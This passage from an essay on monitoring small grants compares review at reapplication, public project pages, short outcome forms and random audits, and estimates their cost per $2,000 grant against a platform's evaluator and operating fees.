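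| Review when a grantee reapplies | $6 | Staff read carefully because a new decision depends on it | Misses people who leave the field or don't need more money |

Public pages work best for projects with a visible product, such as a dataset or a regulation tracker. Grantees who need privacy, such as those studying officials in an authoritarian country, could keep their names off the page while the funder publishes what the money was for and whether they finished the work.

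Reviewing past grants when grantees reapply takes little work and is worth doing, but it can't replace the other methods because it misses people who don't reapply. A random audit covers them, and also gives everyone else a reason to fill in the form honestly, since they can't know whether the funder will call.

For $2,000 grants, the best combination is probably a short form for every grantee and an audit of one grant in ten. The form could be the one that commenters suggested to the Long-Term Future Fund, with a request for a link to any output. The form and audits together would cost about $36 per grant, or less than 2 per cent of the grant. *Lightcone Commons* pays its evaluators 2 per cent of the grants they recommend and charges another 3 per cent to run the platform, which includes checking recipients before payment. On a $2,000 grant that comes to $100, of which the evaluator's $40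 would buy less than an hour of staff time at the rate assumed here.
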